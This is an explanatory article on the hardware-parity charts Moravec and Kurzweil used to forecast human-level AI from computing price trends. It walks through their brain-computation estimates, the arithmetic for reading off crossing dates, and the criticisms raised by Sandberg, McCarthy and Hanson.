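# Early charts of machine intelligence and computing power, and why enthusiasm for them faded

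## What the charts showed and how a date was read off them

From the 1970s to the early 2000s, a few writers used the price of computers to try to forecast when human-level machines would arrive. They plotted how much computing power a fixed sum of money had bought in each year of the twentieth century, marked their estimate of the human brain's computing power on the same scale, and extended the price trend until it reached the mark. These drawings are hardware-parity charts. The mark is the brain estimate, the number of operations per second that a computer would need to do what a human brain does. The crossing date is the year the extended line reaches the mark.

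The main chart makers were Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines with enough power to match the brain in the 2020s, and Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave a date of about 2023. *Brain performance in TEPS*, from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, says that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also estimated the brain's computing performance and deduced a timeline for AI from it. Enthusiasm for the charts faded over the following two decades, and the critique *Singularity missed* (2024) judged Kurzweil's to be at least 23 years off. People are judging the old charts again now that newer charts of AI progress are in wide use.

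### What the axes measure

A typical chart shows years from left to right, from around 1900 to some decades after the author's own time, and computing power per $1,000 from bottom to top. Each point is a historical machine, placed above the year it appeared. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997, and Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the century. Living brains are labelled by height, with an insect low down, a mouse well above it and a human near the top. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, put the animals in a separate column beside the curve, each level with a computer that should be able to reproduce its behaviour.

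Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves are not independent measurements. *Exponential Growth of Computing*, the source note for Kurzweil's 2005 chart, lists Moravec's table of machines among the data sources.

The basic unit on the charts' vertical axis is operations per second, the number of elementary calculations a machine performs each second. Moravec preferred MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a step such as adding two 10-digit numbers. His human level of 100 million MIPS is therefore 10^14 operations per second. Many later writers count FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, explains these operations as additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions of two numbers in a format similar to scientific notation. Instructions and floating-point operations are slightly different, but the difference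 hardly matters on charts that span so many powers of ten. Katja Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, treated the two as roughly comparable because computing power per dollar took only about four years to grow tenfold.

None of these units measures memory. Moravec thought speed could stand in for it, because computers had kept roughly the same ratio of memory to speed throughout their history, about one megabyte per MIPS in a machine that feels comfortable to use. He estimated that the brain had about the same ratio.

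The charts plot price-performance, which is computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, usually stated per $1,000. Moravec mentions that in the early 1980s many AI groups bought a Vax, a computer that cost $100,000 and ran at 1 MIPS. By 1990 a low-end personal computer ran at the same speed and cost $1,000. Ignoring inflation, the Vax belongs at 0.01 MIPS per $1,000 and the personal computer at 1 MIPS, a hundred times higher, even though the two were equally fast.

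Moravec chose $1,000 because a machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only if it costs less than the person. He saw no point in tying up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one human being when millions of real people were available at low cost.

### Why steady doubling looks straight

The chart makers used a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances upward stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 1,000,000. On an ordinary scale, if the human level stood one metre above the baseline, a machine with a hundred-thousandth of that power would stand a hundredth of a millimetre above it, and almost the whole history of computing would lie flat along the bottom edge.

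On this scale, a quantity that doubles at regular intervals climbs the same distance each time, so it traces a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Moravec's chart had thousandfold divisions, and ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so ten doublings fill almost exactly one division. A quantity that doubles every two years climbs one division in 20 years, and one that doubles every year climbs it in 10. In his label for the chart, Moravec described a curve "rising 1000x every 20, now 10, years".

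Readers of the charts usually connected this doubling with Moore's law, the observed doubling of components per chip at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to 24 months. The familiar figure of 18 months is a blend of those two predictions that Moore never stated, according to the blog post *122 years of moores law tesla ai update* (2021). People often use the name for growth in computing power per dollar as well, but that is a different quantity. It can rise because chips hold more transistors, but also because circuits run faster or designers find a better way to arrange the work. The charts also begin decades before anyone had made a chip.

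Moravec's and Kurzweil's points both curved upward on a logarithmic scale, which means that the doubling time was shrinking. Moravec put it at two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s. Kurzweil called the pattern double exponential growth, meaning that the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. Ka-Ping Yee, a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, redrew Kurzweil's chart for a keynote talk because he found the printed version hard to read. He also reported that a straight line would not fit. He then asked for bets on when an affordable desktop machine would approach the computational power of a human brain.

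### Reading off the year

Anyone could settle on a bet with a ruler, or with a short formula. The question is how many times the power that $1,000 buys today must double before it equals the brain estimate. That number is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two. Multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait in years:

crossing date = start year + doubling time × log2(brain estimate / present power)

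In an invented example, $1,000 buys 10^9 operations per second in the year 2000, and the brain estimate is 10^14, which is 100,000 times more. Sixteen doublings multiply by 65,536 and seventeen by 131,072, so closing the gap takes about 16.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 18 months, the wait is 16.6 × 1.5, or about 25 years, and the crossing date is 2025.

For most of that time the machine appears far behind the brain. Halfway through the wait, in 2012, it has about 0.3% of the brain's power, and it reaches 50% only 18 months before it matches the brain. Kurzweil illustrated this with the old story of an emperor who agrees to give one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard, two for the second, four for the third and so on, and notices nothing alarming until the second half of the board. By Kurzweil's count, computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the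 Second World War, which put them just past the middle of the board.

Published dates came from the same arithmetic. Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) says that personal computers were a million times too weak to do the job of a human brain, and that the gap would close in two or three decades. A factor of a million is 19.9 doublings, which take about 20 years at one doubling a year and about 30 years at one every 18 months.

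The predicted date is not very sensitive to errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. The formula takes the logarithm of that estimate, so a tenfold error adds or removes only 3.3 doublings, or 5 years at 18 months per doubling. Kurzweil relied on this when he wrote that estimates higher or lower by orders of magnitude would shift his prediction by a relatively small number of years. Larger errors still matter. Moravec raised his own estimate a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, as he recounts in Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and a change of that size delays the predicted date by 10 years.

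The doubling time multiplies the logarithm, so the wait is proportional to it. In the invented case, the wait is about 17 years with a doubling every 12 months and about 33 years with a doubling every 24 months. The table gives crossing dates for a start in 2000 at 10^9 operations per second per $1,000.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
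|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2013 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 10^14 | 2017 | 2025 | 2033 |
| 10^15 | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |

Moravec had measured all three of these doubling times on his own curve, in different decades. In the middle row, a reader who extended the trend of the late 1990s would get 2017, and one who extended the trend from the 1950s through the 1970s would get 2033. A reader who expected doubling times to keep getting shorter would also get an earlier date. For example, if the first ten doublings take 18 months each and the rest take 12, the crossing comes after about 22 years instead of 25.

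The date also depends on the budget, so one chart can give very different dates for a national laboratory and a household. If power grows in proportion to spending, $10 million buys ten thousand times as much computing as $1,000. That is 13.3 doublings, so at 18 months per doubling, the $10 million machine reaches a given capacity 20 years earlier. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach the capacity of a human brain by 2010, more than a decade before his date for the $1,000 machine.

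### Four assumptions

A crossing date is a date for hardware. It becomes a date for human-level AI only if four further things are true.

1. The brain estimate is right. Moravec got his by comparing the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and then scaling up to the whole brain. In *Robots, After All* he called this step "a risky extrapolation".
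2. The trend continues. Computing power per dollar has to go on doubling at the assumed pace until the crossing, whatever technology that takes. Moravec asked outright whether the pace could last another three decades, and he thought that it could.
3. The software arrives at about the same time as the hardware. A computer with the raw power of a brain does nothing intelligent until somebody has written or trained the right program for it. Kurzweil described hardware capacity as "a necessary but not sufficient condition".
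4. Someone uses the hardware for AI. Enough computing power may exist in the world and be busy with weather forecasts, or cost too much for the people who want to build thinking machines. The choice of $1,000 as the yardstick was Moravec's way of dealing with this, since at that price nearly anyone could try.

In 2015, Grace placed similar conditions on a calculation of her own. It held if Moravec's estimate and the prices were right, and if hardware mattered much more than software.

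The formula includes both the brain estimate and the doubling time, so a reader who doubts either can change it and see how far the date moves. The formula leaves out software and how the computers are used. If the right programs came twenty years after the hardware, the crossing date would be the same, but human-level AI would arrive twenty years after it.

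## Moravec's curve and its moving date, 1974 to 1998

Moravec changed his estimate of the brain's computing power and the doubling time several times over 25 years. He also changed the kind of machine whose arrival he was trying to predict. He wrote out the sequence in April 2004.

| When | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | in about 10 years |
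| Late 1970s | 10^12 | a supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | in about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | a $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

The first two rows assume that someone would pay for a national project comparable to the Apollo Moon landings or the design of nuclear weapons. By the end of the 1970s Moravec could see that no such project was coming for AI, and by the mid-1980s he thought even a single supercomputer for AI unlikely. From then on he asked when an ordinary buyer could afford the hardware. This change matters as much as any of his changes to the brain estimate. Going from $1 billion to $1,000 divides the budget by a million. Computing power per dollar must double about 20 times to make up the difference, which takes 30 years at 18 months per doubling.

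His papers from those years contain the working behind each row, along with a few oddities in the arithmetic.

### A million PDP-10s

In the early 1970s Moravec was working at Stanford on stereo vision, in which a program judges distance by comparing two camera images. The laboratory's PDP-10, the standard computer of AI research at the time, ran about a million instructions per second, too slow to do even this in real time. He concluded that matching a whole nervous system was much further out of reach, and he wrote a first estimate of the gap in 1974. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared the brain with the PDP-10 in two ways.

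In one comparison of the brain with the PDP-10 computer, Moravec counted switching. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change state once every millisecond. That makes 40 × 10^12 changes per second, each worth one bit. For the PDP-10 he counted the choices in a single instruction: one of 32 commands, one of 16 accumulators (which hold numbers during a calculation) and one of 262,144 memory locations. Picking one combination takes 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits, so at a million instructions per second the machine reaches 27 million bits per second. The brain's figure is about 1.5 million times higher, which Moravec rounded to a million.

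He also compared vision programs with the eye, which takes in about ten images a second, each of about a million points. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes these images, is about a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, such as finding edges. If the cortex does as much computation for its size as the retina, human vision amounts to 10,000 simple operations on million-point images every second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then cut this factor to 100,000, reasoning that a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. Two years later, Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, added that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, which raises the estimate for the whole brain to a million PDP-10s, or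 10^12 operations per second at a million instructions per second each.

The two methods agree only because of the cut. Without it, the vision comparison gives 16 million PDP-10s. The 1978 essay has no explicit cut, and Moravec got to 100,000 there by equating 10,000 operations a second with 3 million an hour, when the correct number is 36 million. He may have made a mistake, or he may have applied the earlier cut again without mentioning it. Without the mistake or the cut, his brain estimate would have been about 10^13, the figure he reached by another method in the mid-1980s.

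John McCarthy, an AI pioneer and Moravec's adviser, doubted the conclusions within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he asked for a bigger cut than Moravec had made and pointed out that people could already test the estimate. On Moravec's figures, a single PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, less than two days, to do everything human vision does to one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If nobody could write a program that made sense of one picture in that time, speed could hardly be the only thing missing.

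To estimate when the hardware would be available, Moravec plotted the price of a transistor, which fell from $100 around 1950 to about a twentieth of a cent in 1976. Adjusted for gains in speed and reliability, the price per electronic function had dropped tenfold every five years, so price-performance had doubled every 18 months. He expected prices to fall much faster over the next five years, perhaps a hundredfold, because manufacturers were creating a new mass market by putting processors into washing machines, televisions and soon cars. In 1976 a small computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million of them cost $1 billion. A hundredfold drop by 1981 and another tenfold drop by 1986 would reduce that to $1 million.

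Moravec (1977), in *INTELLIGENT MACHINES*, still thought the gap could close in ten years. By 1978 he no longer assumed a sudden fall in prices, and he estimated the computing power needed in supercomputers, which cost $10 million each and ran about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10. The ten thousand required would have cost $100 billion. If prices fell tenfold every five years, the same power would cost $10 million after 20 years. In two years, his projected date had moved from 1986 to about 1998.

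The slower forecast was more accurate. In the data Moravec published in 1998, the most computing power available per dollar increased about 44-fold between 1977 and 1986, whereas the 1976 forecast had called for a thousandfold increase in a decade.

### The year 2010 in *Mind Children*

In the mid-1980s Moravec made a new estimate based on the retina. He calculated that a computer would need 10^9 operations per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does, and he scaled this up by the number of neurons to 10^13 for the brain. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that one Cray 2, a supercomputer of the day, would match the retina and ten thousand would match the brain. He also included the calculation in his book *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), where he expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by about 2028.

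The book also mentions 2010. Some later critics quote it as Moravec's date for human-level AI, while other readers take it as the date for a supercomputer powerful enough for it.

Moravec wrote that, if computing kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the 10^13 operations per second of a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Both dates are for hardware, at different budgets. These dates fit his price curve reasonably well. The best value in his data for 1986 is 0.76 MIPS per $1,000. If that doubles every two years, $10 million buys 10^13 operations per second in about 2007, and $1,000 buys the same in about 2033.

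Moravec recalled in 2004 that he had also stopped expecting AI researchers to get such a supercomputer, so he had little reason to treat its arrival as the arrival of AI. His timetables from the following years are consistent with this. In 1991 he divided the future of robots into four stages of about a decade each. The robots of 2000 to 2010 would run at a billion operations per second and have roughly the brain power of a reptile. Robots would learn in the 2010s, imagine a task before doing it in the 2020s, and reason about as well as people between 2030 and 2040. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he again expected lizard-like robots by 2010 and a machine with human intellect by 2040. He revised his dates once more in 2009.

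The critics' version does match a forecast Moravec had made ten years earlier, in the 1978 essay, where he drew a parallel between technology and evolution. About 300 million years separated the first neuron from the worm, a similar period separated worms from simple vertebrates, and humans came 300 million years after that. In his parallel, technology reached electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and what he called semi-intelligent machines by 1980. Adding another 30 years, he predicted "truly smart machines by 2010". He used neither a brain estimate nor a price curve for this forecast, and by 1988 he had replaced it with a later date.

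The hardware Moravec forecast for 2010 arrived six years early. In 2004 he reported that Virginia Tech, an American university, had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that cost about $6 million and ran at over 10^13 operations per second. A critic who takes 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI would wrongly count this forecast as a failure.

### From the retina to the brain

For the 1998 paper Moravec redid the scaling from retina to brain, and this produced the estimate of 100 million MIPS that most later writers use. The retina has about 100 million neurons. A million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, and each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, indicating whether the light there differs from one side to the other or has changed from a moment ago. Moravec counted this as a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times a second. A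 robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to make one such detection. The calculation is then:

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS for the brain

The factor of 100,000 is the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. Moravec gave the brain's volume as 1,500 cubic centimetres and described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A retina of that size has a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to be 100,000, the retina has to be about a third of that maximum. Using 30,000 instead of 100,000 changes the computing power required by less than two doublings, which moves the crossing date by two or three years.

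Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed for one layer of simple vision hardly changed between 1976 and 1998. In the 1976 calculation, a PDP-10 running at one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) took 160 seconds to apply one operation to a million points, or 160 instructions per point. Processing ten such images a second would have needed 1,600 MIPS, close to his 1998 figure of 1,000 MIPS. His estimate for the whole brain grew a hundredfold, almost entirely because he increased the number by which he multiplied the vision estimate. That multiplier was about 1,000 in the 1970s, 10,000 in the 1980s and 100,000 in 1998.

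Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), a chapter extract from his next book, *Robot*, that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that produce the same results as groups of about a thousand neurons, as an edge-detecting program does for a patch of retina without copying its cells. Copying the brain cell by cell would require a bigger computer, which would likely arrive later.

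Moravec offered two weak checks on the result, one of them from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov used his brain at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But he had no measurement of that efficiency. If his brain estimate had been ten times higher, the match would have implied an efficiency of one three-hundredth, which would have seemed about as plausible.

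Moravec's other check used memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each one stores a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which at the usual ratio of one megabyte per MIPS again suggests 100 million MIPS. This agreement supports the estimate only if brains have the same ratio of memory to speed as computers. Moravec expected this because people choose computers that work at a human tempo.

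### Sandberg's objections

In one of the readers' comments that the journal published alongside the paper, Anders Sandberg thought the estimates of the brain's capacity seemed fairly robust, but he doubted that the retina was a good sample of the brain. Evolution has optimised the retina heavily, and its wiring is unusually uniform. It also has to be flat, which puts its cells further apart, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing.

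Sandberg also objected to scaling from the retina to the brain by volume, because their structures are so different, and suggested counting neurons instead. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina has 10^8, so the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. He concluded that 100 million MIPS might be ten to a hundred times too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, so by this method Moravec's figure is ten to a hundred times too large.

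Other calculations confirm the direction. Moravec's own estimate had gone up tenfold when he switched from neurons to volume. *Brain limits*, an article on the website of the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, uses neuron counts with wider margins. It estimates that the retina performs 10^10 operations per second and that the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many neurons, for a total of 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Moravec's volume-based figure is at the top of that range.

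In his reply, Moravec defended volume as a measure of computing power but did not mention the mistake about direction. He argued that two small neurons take about as much of the body's resources as one neuron of twice the size, so evolution should favour as much computing as possible in each cubic millimetre, however many cells that takes. A single neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

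Whether to scale by volume or by neuron count depends on how much more a brain neuron does than a retinal one. Moravec's figures equate a retinal neuron to 10 instructions per second and a brain neuron to 1,000. Scaling by volume therefore assumes that the average brain neuron does a hundred times as much as the average retinal neuron, while scaling by count assumes that they do the same. Brain neurons are much larger and many have far more connections, so they seem likely to do more than retinal neurons. But Moravec's example, which he presented only as a possibility, reaches only a factor of 50, even though it uses a very well-connected cell. Neither side had a measurement that could settle the question.

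Moravec granted that the retina may not be typical of the brain and said he would use another structure if he had good computer equivalents for one. He thought his figure for the brain could be too high or too low. Vision is vital and the retina has to be thin and transparent, so evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make the figure too high. But the rest of the brain does not need to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs there, which would make the figure too low.

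Sandberg also made an estimate that didn't use the retina. He assumed the cortex has 30 billion cells in columns of about 100, treated each column as one unit, and rounded the number of columns to 10^8. If each column connects to about 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the cortex needs 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's estimate. The result is sensitive to rounding because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. Thirty billion divided by 100 is 3 × 10^8, and using that figure instead of 10^8 raises the result ninefold.

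Moravec rejected the method of estimating computing power from the amount of switching in a circuit, though he had used it for his own estimates in the 1970s. He argued that the amount of switching is a poor guide to how much useful computing a circuit does, because the circuit's structure can make a huge difference.

Starting from the retina's output does have one advantage over counting parts, because it doesn't require knowing how each cell works. Another commenter, Paul Hughes, believed that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside each neuron, take part in computation, and that Moravec would have to raise his estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his comparison treated the retina as a working whole, so it already covered whatever goes on inside the cells, unless the retina produces results that nobody has noticed. Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence,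 saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything. Moravec's answer holds even if they do, provided they do no more in the rest of the brain than in the retina.

### The crossing date in the 1998 data

The paper's appendix has a little over 130 entries, from a person calculating by hand in 1892 to a Gateway G6-200 personal computer in 1997. For each, Moravec listed the price, the memory, the speed in MIPS and the MIPS per $1,000 in 1997 money. Sandberg had complained that MIPS figures vary with the test and the type of processor. Moravec replied that he took his recent figures from several standard test suites, whose results usually agreed to within a factor of two.

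The Gateway cost $2,950 and ran at 350 MIPS, or 119 MIPS per $1,000. The brain estimate is about 840,000 times higher, a gap of 19.7 doublings. The table gives the dates when a $1,000 machine would reach this estimate and the others in the discussion.

| Method | Brain estimate (MIPS) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron count, 10^11 neurons | 1 million | 2010 | 2017 | 2023 |
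| Neuron count, 10^12 neurons | 10 million | 2013 | 2021 | 2030 |
| Volume (Moravec) | 100 million | 2017 | 2026 | 2036 |
| Cortical columns (Sandberg) | 10 billion | 2023 | 2036 | 2050 |

Moravec wrote that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate", which he said seemed to be a doubling every 12 months. These statements are inconsistent, because doubling every 12 months gives a date of about 2017. A date between 2020 and 2030 requires a doubling time between 14 and 20 months. He also saw hints in the curve of still shorter doubling times to come, which would make the date even earlier.

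Moravec gave no reason for the later date, but his remarks about chips suggest one. He was confident that existing techniques would last about another decade and lead to chips of over 100,000 MIPS. If a $1,000 computer contained such a chip in 2008, its power would still have to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. These would be complete in 2018 if each took 12 months, in 2023 if each took 18 months and in 2028 if each took 24 months. A forecast of the 2020s, with home computers reaching the mark "before 2030", is reasonable for someone who is confident about the next ten years of chip progress and less sure about the ten after that. In the discussion with his reviewers he was less careful and spoke of patiently working towards AI "around 2020".

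The 12-month figure also depends on a short stretch of data. The median entry for 1993 is 5.8 MIPS per $1,000, and reaching 119 in 1997 takes a doubling every 11 months. Measured from the 1990 median of 3.1, the doubling time is 16 months, not much shorter than the 18 months Moravec gave for the 1980s. The faster doubling comes entirely from the last few years, and the data for 1997 consist of a single computer. A doubling every 16 months gives a crossing date of about 2023, in the middle of the range he printed, so his forecast fits his data better than it fits the 12-month figure.

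The same data help explain why the date moved so far after 1976. That year, Moravec forecast that $1 million would buy 10^12 operations per second in 1986. By 1998 he wanted a hundred times the power for a thousandth of the money, and at 18 months per doubling the date was 2026, 40 years later. The harder target accounts for 16.6 doublings, or 25 of those years. The other 15 came from prices falling more slowly than he expected. At the Gateway's prices, and ignoring inflation, $1 million bought about 1.2 × 10^11 operations per second in 1997, so the machine he had forecast for 1986 was still almost five years away.

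## Moravec's claim that computing power sets the pace of AI

A crossing date is a guide to AI only if hardware is what AI researchers lack. Moravec argued that it was, opening his 1998 paper with the claim that AI machines tend to improve at the same pace as researchers get faster computers. If that is right, software should arrive soon after the crossing, because researchers write each new kind of program once they have a machine that can run it.

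Moravec had held a version of this view since at least 1976, when he compared AI with early aviation. Birds and insects showed that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines found it very hard. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the wings once they have some clumsy aeroplanes to learn from. He believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, but that slow machines forced them to look for methods that needed less computation and might not exist. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy called the claim that such brute-force solutions were already known "simply false".

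### The big freeze

By the late 1990s Moravec had a second chart to support the claim, showing the speed of the computers that AI researchers used, whatever they cost. The points stay near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, a period Moravec called the big freeze, then climb to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. A later version, *AI's Sudden Boil*, continues to 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. AI researchers gained almost none of that power, because spending on each of their machines fell nearly as fast as computing power rose. Moravec's *Power and Presence* gives typical prices for each period, and the 1998 paper names some of the machines.

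| Period | Price of a typical AI computer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | PDP-6 |
| 1970s | $1 million | PDP-10 |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | Vax |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | Sun-3 workstation |
| 1990s | a few thousand dollars | personal computer |

The first price is doubtful, since the 1998 paper gives the price of 1960s machines as a few million dollars. The causes of the decline are clearer. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American government funded AI research in case it suddenly succeeded. Military support fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then many more groups were sharing it. In 1990 a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS for $1,000, and nobody needed anything cheaper, so later improvements in price-performance made computers faster instead.

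Moravec used the chart to answer colleagues who thought human-level machines were centuries away because fifty years of work had barely produced the mental powers of an insect. He replied that AI had stalled for thirty of those years, so its record was a poor guide to what researchers would do with faster machines. Since 1990 programs had begun to read text and recognise speech, and robots had driven across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so at 1 MIPS it would have taken almost five years.

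But the chart shows only the computers researchers had, not what they achieved with them, and AI still progressed during the freeze. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, described MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. Within its narrow limits, it did better than medical students or practising doctors. Its designers achieved this by interviewing experts and encoding what they knew, at a time when AI programs had about 1 MIPS. The thaw is also hard to interpret, because researchers in the 1990s had better methods and more data as well as faster machines.

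### A ladder of tasks

Moravec also matched computing speeds with abilities. He used thirty years of work on computer vision to rank the abilities in steps, each of which takes ten times as much computing as the one below.

| MIPS | What a program can do | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | track a white line or spot on a mottled background | early vision programs |
| 10 | follow complex grey patches | smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
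| 100 | follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | long drives by Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles |
| 1,000 | form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings | stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 | find three-dimensional objects in clutter | programs that pick parts out of a bin |

The bin-picking programs took about an hour at 10 MIPS, and Moravec calculated how fast a computer would have to be for them to finish in a useful time. Nobody had run them at 10,000 MIPS, but that thousandfold increase in speed would cut an hour to 3.6 seconds. This example is good evidence for his claim, because the software already existed and only needed a faster computer.

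The human level of 100 million MIPS is four rungs further up, and Moravec had no programs to put on any of them. He said that careers are too short and computer memories too small for such experiments. His figures support this, since a 10 MIPS computer would take 116 days to do one second of the brain's work. But without those experiments, nobody knew whether the missing programs would merely be slow or whether nobody could write them. Every rung is also a vision task, so the ladder offers no direct evidence about reasoning or language.

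Faster computers also changed how people made programs. At 1 MIPS, hand-tuned programs gave the best results. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with many hypotheses, and it had so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure set them better than a person could. Text-reading programs changed in this way as computers passed 100 MIPS. In speech recognition, Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with special circuits that added another 100 MIPS. Sphinx II understood a vocabulary of several thousand words from any English speaker.

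This suggests a way for hardware to help produce software, and deep learning later relied heavily on that method. But Sphinx II needed data as well as speed. Its makers trained it on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers, whom they rewarded with pizza and ice cream.

### Chess

Chess was the main exception to the freeze. Matches between people and machines brought publicity, so computer companies lent chess programmers their best hardware throughout those years. Chess also has a rating system, which provides the measure of performance that the freeze chart lacks. The best programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. They gained roughly 80 rating points for each of about 23 doublings. Moravec gave some of the credit to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings,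 and better scoring of positions. Even so, chess was his best evidence that abilities rise with computing power.

He also took Deep Blue's victory as support for his brain estimate, on the assumption that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. The argument amounts to an equation:

brain estimate × efficiency at chess = power of an equally strong machine

Because the efficiency is unknown, the equation can only set a minimum for the brain's computing power, not confirm an estimate of it. Efficiency can't exceed 100%, so the brain's power must be equivalent to at least Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS, which would rule out the lowest of the estimates based on neuron counts. But this minimum holds only if a machine needs 3 million MIPS to play chess like a champion.

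Rating Kasparov by the number of moves he examined gives a much lower figure. Tech Monitor reported a fact sheet for the match that credited him with examining about two moves a second, against Deep Blue's 200 million. Moravec allowed 16,000 instructions per position, so at two positions a second Kasparov would be worth 0.032 MIPS, about one three-billionth of the brain estimate. Kasparov obviously got more out of each position than Deep Blue did. But for Moravec's efficiency of one-thirtieth to be right, Kasparov's brain had to do the equivalent of 100 million times as much computing per position, and nobody had measured whether it did.

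McCarthy (1997) drew the opposite lesson from the same match. In *AI as Sport*, he wrote that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player to reach its level of play, and he saw this as a measure of how little researchers understood. People consider only promising moves, and they analyse parts of the board separately before combining the results. He argued that on a board four times as wide, a person would play almost as well as before, but programs of the existing kind could no longer search deeply. He believed champion-level play was possible with vastly less computation, and he proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing so that programmers would have to find better methods.

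Later chess programs partly support Moravec. Kasparov later wrote that a smartphone app can be stronger than Deep Blue, and gave this as an example of machines getting faster. But unless the phone executes 3 trillion instructions a second (3 million MIPS), its program must also make better use of each instruction than Moravec allowed for, which would mean that champion chess needs less than 3 million MIPS.

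### Whose computer sets the pace

Discussing the freeze in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one that any researcher could use. If the typical computer mattered, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If the largest mattered, a chart of ordinary machines was irrelevant, and Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had anything faster.

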